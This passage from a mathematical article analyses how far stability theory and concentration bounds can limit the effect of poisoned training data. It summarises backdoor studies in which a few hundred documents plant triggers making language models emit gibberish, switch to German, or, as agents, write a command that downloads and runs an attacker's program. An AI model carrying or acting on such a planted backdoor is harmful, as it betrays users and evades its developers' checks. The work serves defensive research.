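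The result can fail with a different optimiser. Many developers use *momentum*, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) prove in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* that for smooth convex losses, momentum with decay factor m worsens stability by a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), which is about 32 at m = 0.9. However, their measure of stability averages over clean draws. They cite an earlier proof that the uniform stability constant β can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even on convex losses, under Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a form of momentum.

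### When later steps amplify the change

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. Consider a single weight w with loss (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Near 0, a gradient step with step size η multiplies w by about 1 + η, so two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move apart and end up at different minima. If one poisoned gradient pushed the second run across 0, later steps on clean examples would carry it to the minimum on that side.

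Training differs from a sum because changing one gradient slightly changes the weights at which every later gradient is computed, including the gradients of clean examples. Smoothness limits the growth in distance at a shared step to a factor of 1 + sηₜ, but these factors multiply. If sηₜ is always 0.01, the distance could grow 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps.

Hardt and colleagues limit the growth by requiring the step size at step t to be at most a/t, for some constant a. Suppose sa = 1 and training lasts 10 million steps. A difference that arises at step 1,000 can grow 10,000-fold, but one that arises at step 1 million can grow only tenfold.

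They also use the fact that the changed example tends to turn up late. The chance that it appears in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and in that case the proof allows for the largest possible change in the loss, which is 1. Otherwise the two runs are identical up to step t₀, and only the later growth matters. Together,

β ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(s(n − 1))) × (T/t₀)^(sa).

We are free to choose t₀, and a nearly optimal choice gives

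β ≤ ((1 + 1/(sa))/(n − 1)) × (2aL²)^(1/(sa + 1)) × T^(sa/(sa + 1)).

If sa = 1 and 2aL² = 1, the cap simplifies to 2√T/(n − 1). For a million examples and 10 million steps (ten passes through the data), the best t₀ is about 3,160. The chance of encountering the poisoned example by step t₀ and the growth after that step each contribute about 0.0032, for a total of about 0.0063.

A single example can therefore change the loss by less than one percent of its range, but with about 160 examples the bound reaches the full range. McDiarmid's inequality is already vacuous here. The table compares this result with the earlier ones, taking L = 1 in the two middle rows.

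| Procedure, with n = 1 million | Cap | Effect of 250 poisoned examples, at most | McDiarmid's 95 percent range, ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 0.0014 |
| Regularised convex model, λ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.14 |
| Convex SGD, one pass, step size 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Non-convex SGD, ten passes, step size a/t | 0.0063 | 1.6 | 8.6 |

With ten passes through the data, √T/n falls in proportion to 1/√n, so the range stays at 8.6 however large the dataset is. The number of examples that exhaust the cap grows to about 1,600 at n = 100 million, but that is a tenfold smaller share of the data.

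These bounds for SGD hold on average over training seeds. The bound for non-convex losses relies on the changed example being sampled late in training, so it gives no useful limit on the shift caused by an attacker who knows the seed and can replace whichever example is sampled first.

### How realistic the constants are

The non-convex bound is very sensitive to sa. With 2aL² = 1 and the same n and T, the cap is 0.0006 at sa = 1/2, 0.07 at sa = 2 and 0.24 at sa = 3. A developer could lower s with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, but nothing guarantees that s is close to 1/a in a real network.

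The step sizes are a more obvious problem. Under the a/t rule, the step sizes in the last nine of the ten passes add up to 2.3a, about the same as those in the first five steps. Ma, Sui and colleagues remark in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) that practitioners rarely use such a schedule because it trains slowly. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, the image classifier ResNet-18 learned faster and performed better with step sizes that fell like 1/√t. With that schedule, ten million step sizes add up to about 6,300a. At sa = 1, Hardt and colleagues' argument would then allow a difference to grow by a factor of roughly e^6,300.

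Ma and colleagues avoided this problem for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it. Many fully connected and convolutional networks can have this form. The predicted class then depends only on the direction of the weights. When the power is 3, an update with a given step size changes this direction less as the weights get smaller. The loss they study tends to shrink the weights during training, so step sizes that fall like 1/√t can act like step sizes that fall like 1/t. The resulting bound on the expected generalisation gap has the same form as before. However, the proof assumes that the training loss never drops below half the lowest loss achievable on new data, which is positive because some labels are wrong. Networks that fit their training data perfectly violate this assumption.

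Fitting the training data perfectly usually takes many more steps than there are examples. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) note in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* that stability bounds for SGD are typically vacuous when training runs that long. They also object to measuring the distance between weights, because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

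Their own theorem compares predictions instead. It applies to the network with the smallest weights among those that fit the data exactly. If the early layers are stable and the next layer passes on little more than a single number, the whole network is stable, but without such a layer it may not be. The theorem doesn't give a cap, because its definition of stability allows exceptions with some probability over random data. The constants are also large. Even in a favourable case the bound grows like B^(2D), where D is the number of layers and B limits the size of each layer's weights in some network that fits the data. With B = 2 and ten layers, this is about a million.

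*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) applies uniform stability to deep networks trained with a different optimiser, which adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss. The theorems of Ma and El Harzli don't cover transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

### Accuracy and refusal rates

The bounds for SGD and regularised models apply to a loss that changes gradually with the weights. Developers often care more about counts, such as the share of inputs a model classifies correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses. Suppose a filter marks an email as spam if its score is below 0, and gives every legitimate email a score of 0.001. Lowering every score by 0.002 barely changes a gradual loss, but it makes the filter mark all the legitimate emails as spam.

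Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the β of a deterministic procedure can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 only if the procedure returns the same classifier for every training set. Averaging over seeds may bring β below 1, but Hardt and colleagues' theorem can't be used to prove this, because its proof requires a loss with bounded gradients.

Bousquet and Elisseeff solve this by working with the scores. For a support vector machine whose inputs have length at most 1, replacing one training example moves any score by at most 1/(λn), which is 0.0001 in the running example. Therefore, 250 poisoned examples can move a score by at most 0.025, and any input whose score is further than this from the threshold keeps its label. A developer can check this distance using only the poisoned model. If 3 percent of test inputs score within 0.025 of the threshold,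 the accuracy on that test set is within 3 percentage points of what clean training would have given.

Refusal rates have the same problem if a language model always gives its most likely answer, since a tiny change in probability can change which answer is most likely. Sampling answers at random makes the refusal rate change more smoothly with the weights. Even then, small changes in loss add up over a long answer. If the logarithmic loss on each word falls by 0.006, a 100-word answer becomes about 1.8 times as likely.

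### Bounded gradients on the poisoned example

The limit L has to hold for every example an attacker might submit, as well as for the clean data. This can fail even for linear models, because with squared error the gradient on an example grows without bound as its features or target value grow. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore assume bounded inputs, and bounded targets for regression.

If the developer in the running example forgets to enforce the limit, an attacker can submit an input 10,000 times as long as the rest. For a support vector machine, the slope of the loss is proportional to the length of the input. The earlier derivation then gives a bound of 0.5 on this example's effect, up from 0.0001. The next section describes attacks on linear models that need only one example.

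In a deep network, L is finite only if the weights stay bounded as well as the inputs, because the gradient for one layer is typically proportional to the weights in the other layers. A developer can limit the training gradients by clipping them, which a later section examines.

Lei and colleagues avoid the assumption by using the fact that a smooth, non-negative loss has small gradients wherever the loss itself is small. This works on average over clean data, but an attacker can submit a mislabelled example on which the loss is high, so the gradient may be large.

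### Poisoned data and arbitrary updates

Bounded gradients also matter in distributed training, where many workers compute updates on their own data and a central server combines them. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of bad worker. One kind follows the training procedure on poisoned data, so it still sends genuine gradients of length at most L. The other kind can send any numbers, including ones chosen in response to other workers' messages.

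The server knows that up to f of the N workers may be bad, but not which ones. It averages the N − f updates that agree best with one another and discards the rest. Boudou and colleagues then ask how much the loss can change when one example belonging to an *honest* worker changes. If each worker has m examples and the loss is convex, the bound under data poisoning, with a constant step size η, is

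β ≤ 2ηL²T × (f/(N − f) + 1/((N − f)m)).

If the bad workers can send arbitrary updates and make up at least a third of the total, the first fraction becomes at least of order √(f/(N − 2f)). With 7 bad workers out of 15, the original fraction is 0.9 and the square root is 2.6. In a simulation of 15 workers, the measured generalisation error under poisoning closely matched the theory. Arbitrary updates produced a larger error than poisoning, even when fewer than a third of the workers were bad.

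One reason is that workers who can send anything can also react during training, while poisoners have to choose their data before it starts. In the worst-case construction, the workers watch the honest updates for the slight difference that one changed example makes, and then switch to a completely different message.

The first fraction is large even under data poisoning. Suppose 100 workers hold 10,000 examples each. If the server averages all the updates, the cap is 2ηL²T times 0.000001. If it uses the robust rule to guard against 10 bad workers, the multiplier is 0.11, about 100,000 times as large. Boudou and colleagues prove that this is the right order of magnitude in the worst case, because choosing which updates to keep is a kind of threshold. With three workers, for example, the rule averages the two closest updates. If the middle update is almost equally far from the other two, changing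 one example can change which of them the server discards.

Under the robust rule, replacing one honest example can have an effect comparable to replacing all 100,000 examples held by ten workers under a plain average with the same limit on gradients.

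## What do successful attacks reveal about the size of the cap?

A successful attack sets a lower limit on the cap. If 250 poisoned documents move a metric from 0 to 1, some single replacement must move it by at least 1/250. Backdoor experiments on language models imply lower limits of about this size for triggered metrics, and adding clean data barely changed them. In some simpler models, one example can move a triggered metric across nearly its whole range. Clean metrics usually move much less than triggered ones.

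### From an attack to a lower limit

Suppose an attacker replaces k examples and moves F by Δ. We can again swap in the poisoned examples one at a time. The k changes in F add up to Δ, so they cannot all be smaller than Δ/k. At least one swap therefore moves F by Δ/k or more, and

c ≥ Δ/k.

This is the earlier bound of kc, solved for c. A failed attack gives no upper limit on c, because a better attack might have succeeded with the same number of poisoned examples.

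The consequences for McDiarmid's inequality depend on whether training shuffles the data. Without shuffling, each position has its own cap, and the attack only shows that the caps at the k poisoned positions add up to at least Δ. The sum of their squares is then at least Δ²/k, which it reaches when each cap is Δ/k. For Δ = 1 and k = 250, this minimum is 0.004, which gives a 95 percent range of only 0.086, so the theorem could still be useful.

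If training shuffles the examples and F averages over the shuffles, all n examples have the same cap, which is at least Δ/k, so the sum of the squared caps is at least nΔ²/k². With Δ = 1 and k = 250, this lower bound reaches 1 at n = 62,500. McDiarmid's 95 percent range then extends at least 1.36 either side of the mean, and this minimum grows in proportion to √n.

Many experiments add poisoned examples instead of replacing clean ones. The rule still applies, because we can start from the poisoned set and replace each poisoned example with a clean one. If a model trained on clean data ignores the trigger, F falls to about 0 after k replacements.

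### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random, and they trained every combination with three random seeds.

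The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* (unpredictability) of the results. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably degraded at that level. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

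Perplexity has no upper limit, so we must convert these results before applying the Δ/k rule. We can let F be the probability, over training seeds, that the rise exceeds 50. F is then about 0 for clean data and about 1 with 250 poisoned documents, though three seeds give only a rough estimate. Because a threshold can exaggerate a small change, we can also divide the average rise by 200 and cut the result off at 0 and 1. This metric also goes from about 0 to 1. Under either conversion, the cap is at least 1/250, or 0.004.

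The failures with 100 documents slightly raise this lower limit on the cap. Under the first conversion, F is still near 0 at 100 documents, so the other 150 account for nearly all of the change, and the cap is at least about 1/150.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the training sets contained between 3.6 million and 155 million documents. With a cap of 1/250, McDiarmid's 95 percent range would then be ±10 for the smallest set and ±68 for the largest, which is too wide to rule anything out.

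With the favourable constants used in the previous section, Hardt and colleagues' stability bound for non-convex SGD would give a cap of about 0.00016 for one pass through 155 million documents, which is 25 times smaller than 1/250. If a loss that tracks the gibberish had such a small cap, 250 documents could not have had the effect they did, so these runs must either violate the bound's assumptions or have much worse constants.

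### What changes the required number

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute, using a different backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They measured success as the share of triggered outputs that change language, which needs no conversion. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and very little on how much clean data came between them.

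Packing more poisoned examples into each batch, the group of examples behind a single update, made each one somewhat less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. In another test, they took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on purely poisoned batches with the same learning rate. All three learned the backdoor after four batches, or about 4,000 examples, even though the last had seen four times as much clean data as the first.

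Attacks on fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, imply a higher minimum for the cap. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With each dataset, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the success rate above 80 percent. Assuming an unpoisoned model answers English questions in English, one replacement can therefore move the success rate by at least 0.8/90, or about 0.9 percentage points. McDiarmid's 95 percent range is then at least ±0.38 for 1,000 examples and ±3.8 for 100,000.

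The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, strongly affected how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Passing 80 percent took 90 poisoned examples at the lowest rate tested and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times as large. At the highest rate, the cap is therefore at least 4 percentage points. The direction of this effect is expected, because the stability bounds for gradient descent also grow with the step size.

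In a third set of experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They found that the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

fits the results closely for k poisoned examples in a dataset of n. By this formula, a success rate of one half takes about 17 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and about 20 at n = 100,000. More data shifts the curve slightly to the right without flattening it. At the steepest point, one more poisoned example adds about 4.8 percentage points for every n. Each poisoned example came with an extra refusal of a harmful request, so this step involves two replacements, and at least one of them must move the rate by 2.4 points. Souly and colleagues caution that small changes to the data could lead to a different formula.

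They also found that position matters when training does not shuffle the data. When the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero, but the attack was very effective when 100 or more poisoned examples came at the end. The cap can therefore differ greatly between examples when their order is fixed.

*SilentCall* varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. A run counted as backdoored if the attack's success rate reached 90 percent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, but many did from about 1,000. The proportion of poisoned examples had no consistent effect. Near the boundary, whether a run was backdoored depended on the training seed. If different seeds require different numbers of poisoned examples, the success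 rate averaged over seeds rises more gradually, so it may have a smaller cap than the success rate for any one seed.

Clean data can help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes Qwen3-8B, an open language model, answer in German when the user's name is Michael. With 30,000 training examples, success peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of them were poisoned and was zero when all of them were. A defender who tests suspicious data on its own could miss the backdoor. The Δ/k rule still holds, since it applies to any two training sets, but it gives only a weak lower bound on the cap here. Going from no poison to the peak takes 9,000 replacements, so the cap is at least 0.000065.

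### A backdoor that survives later training

F measures the finished model, so any training that follows the poison also affects the cap. Souly and colleagues largely removed the German backdoor with further training. About 100 examples of German questions answered in English brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 percent, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor cannot do.

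In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives ordinary later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands, using clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent write a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

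Hu and colleagues sampled 32 outputs for each of about 1,000 prompts that contained the trigger. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 outputs contained the malicious command. They also report Pass@1, the share of all outputs that contained it. Both measures rely on matching text. A separate language model classified over 90 percent of a sample of the matches as commands that would run.

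The attack worked best with a trigger that can occur in ordinary user requests. The table gives this trigger's results after all three stages, averaged over three seeds, for the stronger of two kinds of poisoned document.

| Model size | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The averages hide large differences between seeds. At 1.7 billion parameters, Pass@32 ranged from 24 to 84 percent.

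A rare string, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, worked much less well. In the largest model, Pass@32 was 10.5 percent and Pass@1 was 1.8 percent. If every output had an independent 1.8 percent chance of containing the command, 32 attempts would succeed on about 44 percent of prompts, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. Pass@32 is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets many attempts and needs only one to work, while Pass@1 better reflects a typical output.

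The clean stages did not remove the backdoor. For the ordinary trigger in the largest model, Pass@32 was 30.2 percent after the initial training, 92.0 after fine-tuning, 91.3 after preference training and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain the jump after fine-tuning by saying that the model first had to learn the format of a conversation.

However, this attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, so it reveals little about the cap. The next table compares the limits from three metrics. The last column gives the number of shuffled training examples at which McDiarmid's 95 percent range, computed with the smallest cap consistent with the attack, reaches ±1.

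| Triggered metric | k | Δ | Cap is at least | Range reaches ±1 at n = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after initial training (converted) | 250 | 1 | 0.004 | 34,000 |
| German answers after fine-tuning | 90 | 0.8 | 0.009 | 6,900 |
| Malicious command, Pass@1 | 500,000 | 0.51 | 0.000001 | 520 billion |

The malicious documents averaged about 200 tokens. Even if the clean ones were equally short, the training set would have contained about 500 million documents, far fewer than 520 billion. The attack is therefore compatible with a cap small enough for McDiarmid's inequality to be useful.

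Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, with one run for each setting. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model had a Pass@32 of 1.4 percent and a Pass@1 of 0.07 percent. With 250 documents, none of their five runs produced the command. A specific command that has to survive three more stages of training may be harder to plant than gibberish. The five failed runs do not prove that the cap is small, since another set of 250 documents might work.

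### When one example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a single example. Earlier proofs assumed the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. In this proof, the attacker needs only general facts, such as the number of examples, the maximum length of a clean input and the training settings.

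Their first theorem concerns the support vector machine, a linear classifier, with regularisation strength λ as in the previous section. The loss on an example is zero when its score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. The weights w that minimise the regularised loss are a sum of contributions from the training examples. Each example with nonzero loss contributes its input, multiplied by the sign of its label and divided by 2λn.

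Suppose the poisoned input has length r and label +1, and its score is still below 1. Its own contribution to the weights then raises its score by r²/(2λn). Let R be the maximum length of a clean input, and suppose the cosine of the angle between the poisoned input and any clean one is at most τ in size. Each clean example can lower the poisoned example's score by at most rτR/(2λn), so all of them together can lower it by at most rτR/(2λ). If

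r² − nτRr ≥ 2λn,

the score must be at least 1 after all, which contradicts the assumption. The classifier therefore has to learn the poisoned example. A length of nτR + √(2λn) is always enough. At test time, shifting any clean input far enough in the same direction gives it the attacker's label.

The required length can be very large. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most inputs, so τ is small, but the condition multiplies τ by n. For 1,000 unrelated inputs of 784 numbers each, the largest cosine is typically around 0.12, so the theorem requires a poisoned input more than 100 times as long as any clean one.

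If the clean data have no component in some direction, as in Manoj and Blum's construction, an attacker who knows this direction can make τ zero, and any length above √(2λn) is enough. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned classifier then gives clean inputs the same scores as one trained without the poison. Let F be the share of triggered inputs from the other class that receive the attacker's label. The clean classifier gives the unused direction no weight, so F starts at that classifier's error rate on the other class. One poisoned example raises F to 1, so if the error rate is 5 percent, the cap is at least 0.95, however large n is.

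This doesn't contradict the cap of 1/(λn) on changes in the score, because the cap assumes inputs of length at most 1. With λ = 0.01 and a million examples, the poisoned input would need a length of about 141, so a developer could exclude it by limiting inputs to length 1. With λ = 1/(2n), the setting in Peinemann and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned input only needs a length just above 1. Regularisation is then so weak that the stability bound L²/(λn) equals 2 even for L = 1, which is too large to rule anything out.

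Similar theorems cover linear regression and ReLU networks, whose layers compute weighted sums and replace negative values with zero. The regression theorem also assumes that the attacker can query the poisoned model. The network theorem requires very wide layers without constant terms, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and training errors that remain bounded. If the poisoned input is longer than a threshold that depends on these quantities, the network will very probably learn it. Guaranteeing that the trigger works on every input also requires a limit on how sharply the network's output changes near the poisoned input.

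In practice, much shorter inputs worked. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear models and networks with three or five hidden layers on seven datasets, including spam, phishing, handwritten digits and photographs, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. One poisoned example made the classifiers give the attacker's label to every triggered test input. On three datasets (Spambase, CIFAR-10 and a set of voice measurements), the poisoned input was no longer than the longest clean one, so a length limit set by the clean data would not have removed it. The trigger also stayed within that limit on Spambase, but on CIFAR-10 it was about four times the limit. Peinemann and colleagues did not test whether other filters would have caught the poison.

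### How much clean metrics move

The attacks on language models left clean metrics almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard benchmarks on a poisoned Pythia model, and no score differed from the original model's by more than one percentage point. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, the average benchmark score was 58.5 percent with poison and 58.3 percent without. After the later stages of training, their poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks.

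These figures do not give an upper limit on the cap for clean metrics, because the attackers were trying to leave those metrics alone. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured damage to clean performance directly. They trained language models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters and inserted text that was either gibberish or a switch from English to French. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size at the same point in training. If ε is the share of poisoned tokens, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly

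Cε^a,

for some constants C and a.

Standard smooth theory predicts a = 2. At the minimum of a smooth loss, the slope is zero, so moving the weights a small distance d raises the loss in proportion to d². Poisoning a share ε of the training data changes the slope of the training objective in proportion to ε, which moves its minimum by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss therefore rises in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove this for losses that are smooth enough and curve upward in every direction at the minimum.

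The measured exponents instead started near 1 early in training, then fell toward 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. By the end of the planned training runs, larger models had larger exponents. If training stops before the model reaches the minimum of the clean loss, the loss still has a slope at that point, which would explain an exponent of 1. To explain other fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues propose that the loss is nearly flat in many directions and that longer training gradually lets the poison move the model along them.

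### Extrapolating to one example

One poisoned example among n of equal length is a poisoning rate of ε = 1/n. If the power law still held at that rate, the example would shift the metric by about Cn^(−a). McDiarmid's range shrinks with more data only if the cap falls faster than 1/√n, so a must exceed 1/2. With C = 1 and a million examples, an exponent of 1/4 would give a 95 percent range of ±43.

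The cap also has to cover training sets that already contain poison. At a poison rate of ε, one more poisoned example adds about aCε^(a−1)/n. If a is greater than 1, this increases with ε, so the cap falls only in proportion to 1/n, even when the first poisoned example has a much smaller effect. If a is less than 1, the first example has the largest effect, and the estimate Cn^(−a) still holds. The threshold for a is still 1/2 in both cases.

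This is a very long extrapolation. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, and they warn that the law may fail when ε is very small. In their theory of language-model training, the exponent returns to 1 if ε shrinks while the training length T stays fixed, so the exponents near 0 in small models probably do not describe the effect of a single example. But larger datasets usually mean longer training, and in the same theory the influence of poison can grow like T^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. If T grows in proportion to n, one example's effect could fall as slowly as n^(γ−1), which is faster than 1/√n only when γ is below 1/2.

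They also solve a simplified regression model exactly. The exponent describing how damage scales with ε depends on the ratio of data to parameters. In one case, the exponent is 1/2 if that ratio stays fixed as ε shrinks, but 1 if data become plentiful relative to parameters first. Both figures assume that the developer adjusts a cutoff on extreme values to suit each poison rate. If the ratio and the cutoff are both fixed, the damage from a little poison is proportional to ε. The cap compares two runs of the same training procedure, so the exponent for a fixed cutoff is the relevant one.

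Finally, the measured damage comes from particular kinds of poison, none of them designed to raise clean perplexity. A different poisoned example could do more harm, so an exponent above 1/2 would not guarantee that McDiarmid's inequality is useful. An exponent below 1/2 would make the inequality uninformative for this metric if it persisted down to a single example.

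## Is it enough that most examples have little influence?

It is often enough that most examples have little influence when the data is clean. Several theorems extend McDiarmid's inequality to metrics that a single example can change a lot, as long as random draws almost never produce such an example. These theorems give much weaker protection against poisoning, because an attacker can choose those rare examples. Measurements of influence have a similar weakness, because they only describe examples the developer already has.

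### Theorems that tolerate rare large changes

The bound from McDiarmid's inequality depends on the worst-case cap even if the worst case is extremely rare, as Kontorovich (2013) points out in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*. For example, the spam filter that records the share of spam emails containing the word "refund" has a cap of 1 because a training set might contain only one spam email. If about half of all emails are spam, a random training set of 10,000 emails will practically never contain only one.

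Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, proved a version that sets these cases aside. Choose a collection Y of likely training sets. Let p be the probability that a clean training set falls outside Y, and let M be the average of F over the training sets inside it. Suppose that for any two training sets in Y, the values of F differ by at most the sum of the caps cᵢ at the positions where the two sets differ. Then for any t ≥ 0,

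P(F − M ≥ t) ≤ p + exp(−2(t − pC)₊² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)),

where C = c₁ + … + cₙ, and the subscript + means that a negative value counts as zero. Doubling the right-hand side gives the two-sided form. Outside Y, F can behave in any way at all.

The proof replaces F with another metric, G. G(S) is the lowest value, over all training sets T in Y, of F(T) plus the caps at the positions where S and T differ. G equals F on Y, and changing one example in any training set changes G by at most the cap at that position, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to G. The term p accounts for the training sets outside Y, where F and G may differ, and pC accounts for the possible gap between M and the average of G.

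For the spam filter, let Y contain every training set with at least 4,500 spam emails, and suppose each email is spam with probability one half. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the number of spam emails shows that p is at most exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Inside Y, replacing one email changes the share by at most 1/4,500. We can get from any training set in Y to any other without leaving Y by making the swaps that add spam first, so the changes add up as the theorem requires. The sum of the squared caps is 10,000/4,500², or about 0.0005, which gives a 95 percent range of ±0.03. The ordinary inequality, with its cap of 1, gives ±136.

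Other theorems define the exceptions differently. Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, draw both the training set and the replacement at random. They allow a large change with a probability that is exponentially small in n, and otherwise require the change to be at most λ/n, for some constant λ. For large n and small t, they obtain

P(|F − E F| ≥ t) ≤ 4 exp(−t²n/(40λ²)).

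McDiarmid's exponent for a cap of λ/n is 80 times as large, so allowing exceptions makes the range roughly nine times as wide. Kutin and Niyogi wanted to cover procedures such as choosing the classifier from a fixed list that makes the fewest training errors. One example can decide the choice when two classifiers are almost tied, but on most training sets one classifier is clearly ahead.

*On the method of typical bounded differences* (Warnke, 2012) puts a small cap on the effect of any replacement when the starting set is typical, and a larger cap otherwise. Warnke applies this to the number of triangles in a random network, where a new link creates one triangle for each neighbour that its two endpoints share. In a network of 10,000 points where each pair is linked with probability 0.1, two points typically share about 100 neighbours, but they could share 9,998. For a network of n points,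 the ordinary inequality becomes trivial once the link probability falls to around n^(−1/3), while Warnke's version still works almost down to n^(−2/3).

It is also possible to work with average changes alone. Nissim and Stemmer (2017), in *Concentration Bounds for High Sensitivity Functions Through Differential Privacy*, bound the tail using the expected size of the changes that exceed some threshold. The older Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance. If S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the training set S with example i replaced by a fresh random draw, then

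Var F ≤ ½ (E[(F(S) − F(S⁽¹⁾))²] + … + E[(F(S) − F(S⁽ⁿ⁾))²]).

A large change now counts only in proportion to its probability. For example, the metric might be 1 if a particular string occurs in the training set and 0 otherwise, with one clean example in a billion containing the string. A random replacement then adds or removes the string with probability about two in a billion, so with a million examples the variance is at most 0.001. The true variance is almost exactly that, because about one clean training set in a thousand contains the string. A variance gives a weaker guarantee about large deviations than McDiarmid's exponential bound, but McDiarmid's bound is vacuous here.

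### What an attacker can do with the exceptions

All of these theorems discount training sets that are unlikely to come up by chance. An attacker can create one of those sets deliberately, however unlikely it is, if they can replace enough examples.

In the spam filter example, an attacker would have to replace around 500 of the about 5,000 spam emails in a typical training set to move it out of Y. One replacement is enough in the string example, even if the string is so long that p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the extended inequality guarantees that F is almost certainly 0 on clean data.

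Combes's condition limits an attack that stays inside Y. If the clean set and the poisoned set both belong to Y, their values of F differ by at most kc. The developer of the spam filter can check the poisoned set by counting its spam emails. If there are at least 4,500, then 250 poisoned emails have moved the share by at most 250/4,500, or 0.056, unless the clean set was one of the extremely rare exceptions. The developer can't run such a check for an unknown string. For a deep network, a suitable Y would have to exclude every backdoor trigger an attacker might invent.

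Warnke's condition comes closer to what a defender needs, because his small cap applies to any replacement, including a malicious one. However, the small cap is guaranteed only for the first replacement, because the training set may no longer be typical afterward, and then the larger cap applies. In the earlier example, the metric stays at 0 until the training set contains 250 copies of a phrase. If clean data never contain the phrase, we can call every training set with at most 248 copies typical, and the small cap is then zero. An attacker with 250 documents still moves the metric from 0 to 1.

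The conditions of Kutin and Niyogi, of Nissim and Stemmer, and of Efron–Stein don't cover even one poisoned example, because they assume the replacement example comes from the clean source.

### Measuring the influence of real examples

A developer who cannot prove a cap might try to measure how much individual examples matter. Researchers call this *training data attribution*. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, training again and comparing the results. Because training is random, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines the true influence of an example as the average change over training runs.

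That average takes a lot of compute to measure. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*) trained an image classifier on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half. For the median test image, the seed caused 3.4 times as much variance in the model's output as the choice of half did. When they fine-tuned language models on two text datasets, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39.

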